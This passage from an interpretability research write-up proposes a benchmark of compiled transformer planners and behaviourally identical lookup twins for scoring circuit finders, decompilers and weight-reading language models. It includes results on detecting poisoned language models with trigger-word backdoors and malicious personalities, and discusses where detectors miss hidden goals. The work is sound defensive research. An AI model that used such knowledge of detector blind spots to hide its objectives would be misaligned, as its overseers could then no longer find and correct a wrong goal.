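No one seems to have tried any of these treatments on a program that searches. The published examples are programs that count, sort, check brackets, calculate, track objects or write stories. The compiled processor inside Qwen could run a search program, but only one supplied as part of its input.

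A builder should apply the same treatments to the planner and its lookup twin, starting with those that reduce certainty the least. Rotation comes first because it reduces certainty very little and shows whether a detector depends on single dimensions. Next, the builder can compress the planner a few dimensions at a time, repeat the interchange interventions at each size, and keep the smallest version that passes them all. If a detector works on the rotated planner but fails on the compressed one, superposition is the likely cause.

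The InterpBench method should follow, using the planner that reads its map from the input. It is probably the most useful way to test a detector meant for trained networks, because it changes all the weights but still fixes where each variable is located. Adding the planner to a language model, to test whether a detector can find a small search among many unrelated features, is worth the effort only for detectors that have passed these earlier tests. Tracr-Injection should come last. Before using it to judge a detector, the builder would have to show that the fine-tuned model still plans correctly on maps outside its training data.

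## Scoring detection methods on compiled planners

Because a compiled planner comes with its program, an examiner can mark a detection method's claims about it one by one.

### The answer key

For the six-node planner and its lookup twin, the answers are:

| Question | Planner | Lookup twin |
|---|---|---|
| Does a search determine the output? | Yes, in three rounds | No |
| Where is the map? | Attention in layers 2, 3, 5 and 9 | Only implicit in the stored answers |
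| Where are the distances? | 14 dimensions, written in layers 1, 3, 5 and 7 | Nowhere |
| Where is the goal? | The "G" token, then the first `number` and `distance` | The "G" token, then `target` |
| What makes the choice? | Attention in layer 9 | Feed-forward half of layer 2 |
| What are the outputs if the goal moves from node 4 to node 3? | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 |

The examiner should mark each row separately, because a method can name the right goal and still mistake the twin for a planner.

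A detection method should have to identify what each component does, not just which components matter. Of the 18 half-layers in the clean planner, 12 contain non-zero weights, and all 12 belong to the program, so a script that merely listed the non-zero components would get full marks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* sets the harder task of explaining components for the InterpBench networks. It traces each component back to the RASP variable it implements and scores language-model agents on their explanations.

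Answer keys for trained networks are less reliable than those for compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues examined the mechanism in GPT-2 small that identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. They found that some components outside the accepted circuit affect the output more than some inside it, so a detection method that disagrees with that circuit may be right.

### Circuit finders

A circuit is the set of components and connections that a network uses for a task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced a circuit finder called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and tested it on networks that included two from Tracr. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the value that passes along each connection and permanently removing the connection if the output hardly changes.

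The replacement can be zero or the value from another input, and the choice matters a great deal. These are ACDC's scores for finding the right connections, where 1 is perfect:

| Network | Values from other inputs | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr: fraction of "x" tokens | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr: reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 small: which of two people | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| GPT-2 small: a later year | 0.853 | 0.701 |

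Replacing activations with zeros gave perfect results on the compiled networks but worse results on the trained ones, so someone who had tuned ACDC on Tracr networks would have picked the wrong setting for GPT-2.

This can happen in the third round of the six-node planner. By then the search has reached every node, whatever the goal. If ACDC replaces the output of the third `near` head with its value from another valid input, none of the 36 answers changes, so ACDC removes the head. If it uses zeros instead, every node counts as unreached in that round and every distance goes up by one. The planner still finds a neighbour one step closer to the goal for each of the other nodes, but the goal node no longer has distance 0 and its output is empty. Six answers change, so ACDC keeps the head.

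Both results are defensible, because the head is part of the program, but on valid inputs it makes no difference which goal its values come from. The examiner has to decide beforehand which answer counts as right. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several checks instead of one score because the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods.

Positional information causes a similar problem. Conmy and colleagues had to randomize it in the replacement inputs because otherwise ACDC missed every component that depended only on position. In the planner, `node` is the same for every input, so copying it from another run has no effect.

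Gupta and colleagues later compared five circuit finders on their 16 main InterpBench networks. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. A random ACDC score is higher than a random subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. The same comparison with edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, gives 91%. A variant of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over ten points between the replacement and the real value did about as well as ACDC.

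The variant might still fail on the clean planner. Suppose it estimates the effect of raising a node's `share` from 0 to 0.25, which changes `reached` from 0 to 1. The threshold step rises only between 0.073 and 0.083. If the variant uses ten points at 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and so on, one falls on the slope and the estimate is 2.5 instead of 1. If it uses ten points at 0.0125, 0.0375, 0.0625, 0.0875 and so on, none falls on the slope and the estimate is 0.

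ACDC did at least as well on the Tracr network as on the retrained one for most tasks, although it did worse on five tasks when scored on connections. This supports the view that clean networks are usually the easier test.

Some newer methods are trained on examples of known circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that *InterpBench* has too few distinct cases for this training, and adds more. It uses 25 cases for cross-validation and holds out 16 for the final test, keeping related cases on the same side of that split. A planner, its twin and their treated versions would also need to be kept together, since a method trained on one could recognize the others.

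### Decompilers

A decompiler goes further and tries to recover the whole program from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways:

| | Identical program | Program with the same behaviour |
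|---|---|---|
| Decompiler sees the correct code so far | 30% | 41% |
| Decompiler sees only its own code so far | 26% | 73% |

The paper's summary gives the best figure from each column, more than 30% and more than 70%, but no single way of running the decompiler achieved both. Only the second way can be used when the program is unknown.

The 73% is also the wrong score for planners. A lookup twin behaves the same as the planner, so a decompiler that returned the twin's code for the planner's weights would count as correct. The examiner would have to compare the programs themselves, or at least their intermediate variables.

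This decompiler couldn't return the six-node planner. It picks a program's functions from a fixed list, so it can't express a particular map. Its training programs also contained at most two `SequenceMap` operations, and the planner has four.

Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis, shows what happens when the weights become more natural. Baker trained separate decompilers for clean Tracr networks, compressed ones, and networks trained from scratch to copy each step of a compiled one. A token here is one element of the program, such as an operation or a variable:

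| Networks | Training examples | Tokens right | Programs with over 70% of tokens right | Whole programs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | about 900,000 | 73% | 60% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 distinct | 66% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Trained to copy | 71,000 | 60% | 8% | 0.0% |

The share of mostly correct programs collapses even though the share of correct tokens falls slowly. Part of the drop may come from the smaller training sets and smaller decompilers Baker used for the treated networks. Even so, the average number of correct tokens is a poor measure of whether anyone could use the result.

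*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports a method that recovered short programs from small transformers that were trained rather than compiled. These transformers had learned formal tasks and could solve inputs longer than those in training. The recovered programs can be tested against the network's behaviour and internal values, but there is no original program to compare them with.

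### Language models that read weights

In the best result so far, from the replication by Goworek and colleagues, a Python version of Astra's Breakout network matched the network in all 49,189 tested states. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the Python version. They could analyse the weights with Python but were not allowed to run the network or the game, and they succeeded even without being told what the game was. They also decompiled three weaker networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and reproduced their mistakes in every tested state. A method has to reproduce such mistakes to find a wrong goal, since a model that only guessed the sensible strategy would have corrected them.

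Matching behaviour was enough here because the written network contains no search that the models could fail to recover. On a planner, the same models would also have to recover the search rather than return a lookup table that gives the same outputs.

Astra and Opus 5.5 did less well with trained networks. Each named the right game in all 12 of its attempts on four game-playing networks, and their accuracy fell to chance when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights. But a simple heat map of the first layer also shows where the objects in each game appear. On networks for three new games, Astra worked out the layout but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stand still to hit them.

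Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to tell poisoned language models from clean ones by reading the weights as text, without running any code. The poisoned models wrote gibberish after a trigger word. Astra identified a model poisoned throughout training in 10 of 10 runs and one poisoned afterwards in 7 of 10. Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. In another test, small add-ons gave a model a harmless or malicious personality, and Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would rarely do that well, but all 32 cases came from four add-ons.

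Astra never found the trigger or described what the poisoned models did. In the 10 successful runs, it pointed to rare tokens that only the poisoned model had learned, probably from the gibberish. A detection method could likewise pick out every planner from a side effect of the search without revealing the planners' goals.

None of these studies used a compiled planner to test a method for finding an inner objective. Thurnherr and Riesen mention detecting "deceptive tendencies" only as future work. Sun and Toneva come closest. Their comparison of sorting and counting distinguishes networks that behave the same but use different algorithms, although none of their programs has a goal.

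### A test set

A first test set could use 20 maps of six to eight nodes, chosen so that no two routes tie. For each map, the builder compiles a planner and a lookup-table model that gives the same answers.

To test whether a method can find the goal, the builder uses the doors and red objects from the section on goals. Ten planners head for doors and ten for red objects, and each twin has the same target as its planner. The method may run the networks only on inputs with one red door, where both goals lead to the same outputs. If it could use other inputs, it could put the door and the red object in different places and identify the goal from behaviour alone.

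On the permitted inputs, the activations are also the same for both goals, because only the weights for the tokens "D" and "R" differ. A method that reads only activations therefore has to guess. This result is fair, since the method would have the same problem with a trained network whose wrong goal never showed in training. However, the examiner should report it separately from failures to find a visible goal.

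The builder should give both networks in each pair the same number of layers and the same width, so that their size doesn't reveal which one is the twin. Adding empty layers would leave the twin with more zeros, so some of the padding should be non-zero weights that don't affect the output. In half of the twins, this padding could be a complete working planner whose result the rest of the network ignores. A method that finds distances and concludes that the network searches would then give a false alarm.

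Each of the 40 networks appears in four versions: clean, rotated, compressed and retrained with the InterpBench method, for a total of 160 networks. Retraining takes one to eight hours per network, so retraining all 40 takes 40 to 320 hours on one graphics card. The builder should check every treated version with interchange interventions and leave out any pair in which one network no longer follows its program.

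The retrained versions need maps in the input, but a twin that covers every possible six-node map would need a huge table. The builder could instead fix a ring of six links and let six others vary. This gives 64 maps and, with six positions for the goal, 384 inputs for each target. The twin's table has 2,304 answers, and there are 147,456 pairs of inputs for the interventions.

The main set should exclude a few planners of other designs, such as the looped one without distances or one that lists whole plans. Testing a method on them shows whether it detects search in general or only the spreading of distances. The builder should also remove variable names from the files and renumber the nodes at random, especially if the method uses a language model.

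Two controls check whether the test works. The first is a script that is given only the share of zero weights in each network. If it can distinguish planners from twins, the disguise has failed and the other scores mean little. The second control, which Goworek and colleagues also used, runs the method on networks with shuffled weights. If the method still reports a search, its report isn't based on what the network computes.

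### What 20 cases can show

Suppose a method reports a search in 16 of the 20 clean planners and 3 of the 20 clean twins. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 15%. With so few cases, the true rates could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range for an observed rate $p$ in $n$ cases:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

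With $z = 1.96$, ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time:

| Result | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 planners | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 3 of 20 twins | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 20 of 20 planners | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 0 of 20 twins | 0% | 0% to 16% |

The two ranges for the example don't overlap, so the method distinguishes planners from twins. But even a method with no false alarms on 20 twins could have a true false alarm rate as high as 16%. To bring that limit below 5%, the examiner would need to test 73 twins with no false alarms.

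False alarms matter most when planners are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 networks contain a planner and the rates from the example apply. The method would find 8 of the 10 planners but also wrongly flag about 149 of the other 990 networks, so only 5% of the flagged networks would contain a planner. Across the range given for the false-alarm rate, that share would vary from 2% to 14%.

The examiner should also decide in advance whether planners the method missed count as wrong answers when scoring the goals. If the method finds 16 of 20 planners and identifies the right goal for 12 of them, guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time when only the 16 are scored, and 25% of the time when the four missed planners count as wrong.

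For the treated versions, the examiner can compare results map by map. Suppose the method finds 11 of the rotated planners, having lost 6 that it found in the clean version and gained 1. If rotation made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would occur in about 12.5% of such tests:

$$2 \times \frac{7 + 1}{2^7} = 0.125$$

A fall from 16 to 11 could still be due to chance, but a fall from 16 to 8 with no gains would be convincing (p = 0.008).

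These calculations treat the 20 maps as independent. Running the method ten times on one planner would show how consistent it is, but it wouldn't add nine more cases.

### What passing and failing mean

According to Thurnherr and Scheurer, a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret those compiled by Tracr, so failing on a clean planner counts against it.

This argument has exceptions. With values copied from other inputs, ACDC scored 0.869 on one of GPT-2's circuits and 0.200 on Tracr's network for reversing lists. A developer whose method fails on the clean planner can therefore reasonably object that it was made for trained networks. Testing the method on the retrained versions can settle many such disputes, because all their weights come from training. The objection was probably right if the method works there. If it fails there too, the developer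 can no longer blame the unusual weights, unless the method needs something else that the retrained networks lack, such as normal gradients.

Gupta and colleagues similarly expect that a method that can't find the right circuits in their benchmark's small networks won't give faithful results in large language models. They also warn that success on the benchmark may not carry over to those models, since each small network performs only one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) mentions the same concern about synthetic benchmarks in general.

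How a method fails also affects what it can be used for. A method that detects search in nearly every planner and twin may be detecting goals instead. It could still be useful for redirecting a network, but not for finding optimizers. A method that recognizes planners but can't identify their goals could help researchers choose which networks to examine more closely. If a method succeeds only on the clean versions, it may depend on exact zeros or separate dimensions, and there is no reason yet to use it on a trained network.

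If the method passed every version, it would be worth trying on trained networks whose mechanisms researchers have already studied. Sun and Toneva did this with their similarity score, testing it on their RASP-based networks and then applying it to language models that complete sentences about two people. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits for this task. The score agrees with those studies, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. For a method that finds goals, the Sokoban network would be a good next test.
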